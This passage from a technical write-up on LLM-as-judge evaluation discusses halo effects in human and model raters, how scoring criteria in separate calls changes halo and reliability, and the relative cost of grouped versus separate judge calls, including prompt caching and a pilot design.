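The human raters' scores were the same in both calibrations, but the estimate of each essay's quality probably changed. When the model includes only the two human raters, the estimate largely reflects their shared opinion of the essay. Once the eleven LLM judges are added, it mostly reflects the judges' opinion, so a person who likes an essay more than the judges do will seem too generous on every trait at once. If this explanation is right, the shared calibration exaggerates human halo.

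Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved and notes that the follow-up came only after the first result was known. Halo measurements from studies with different essays or calibrations therefore can't show whether LLM judges are better or worse than people.

#### Why halo matters for a total score

A checklist score averages many verdicts, which helps because errors on different items partly cancel out. Halo limits this, since it pushes the errors in the same direction. If the errors on k items are equally large and each pair correlates at ρ, the average is only as reliable as one based on this many independent items:

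k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Scoring each competency in a separate call reduced the median halo of six cheaper judges from .31 to .16 on 125 essays, and the halo fell for five of the six. As a rough illustration, putting these values into the formula would make ten items equivalent to 2.6 independent ones when grouped and 4.1 when separate. The numbers for a real checklist may be quite different, because these judges scored essays on a scale.

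Reducing halo doesn't guarantee better scores. On Rao and Callison-Burch's learner essays, Luna and Gemini agreed with people less often when they scored each trait separately. Separate calls are most useful when a developer wants to know which qualities an answer lacks, because halo makes the scores for different qualities more alike.

### Counting the calls

Suppose a developer has 500 answers and 10 criteria, and may want to average over 3 orders of the criteria. Costs in the table are relative to one grouped call per answer, which is set to 1.

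| Design | Calls | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria in one call, one order | 500 | 1 |
| All criteria in one call, three random orders | 500 × 3 = 1,500 | 3 |
| One yes-or-no criterion per call | 500 × 10 = 5,000 | 2.1 to 2.5 |
| One scored criterion per call, three orders of the score options | 500 × 10 × 3 = 15,000 | 6.2 to 7.4 |

In Rao and Callison-Burch's set of dialogues, which also had ten criteria each, separate calls meant ten times as many requests but cost only 2.1 times as much for DeepSeek and 2.5 times as much for Gemini. Over all nine sets, 5,003 separate requests cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as 1,021 grouped ones. Cost rises less than the number of requests mainly because the judge reasons about every criterion and explains every verdict in either design, and this output is the largest part of the bill.

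On these estimates, checking one yes-or-no criterion per call costs less than making three grouped calls with the criteria shuffled, even though it takes more than three times as many calls. The saving depends on the judge writing explanations. If it answers only "yes" or "no", most of the cost comes from reading the input, and ten separate calls could cost nearly ten times as much as one grouped call.

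Prompt caching can reduce that cost by letting a provider charge less for opening text that several requests share. Rao and Callison-Burch's prompts put the criterion before the answer, so Luna's provider charged full price for reading the answer almost every time. Moving the criterion to the end would let the cache cover both the instructions and the answer, but it could also change some verdicts.

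A pilot on 50 human-labelled answers would need 150 grouped calls, one per answer for each of three criteria orders, and 500 separate calls. If the grouped verdicts hardly change with the order and match the human labels as well as the separate verdicts do, the developer can judge the full set with 500 grouped calls.
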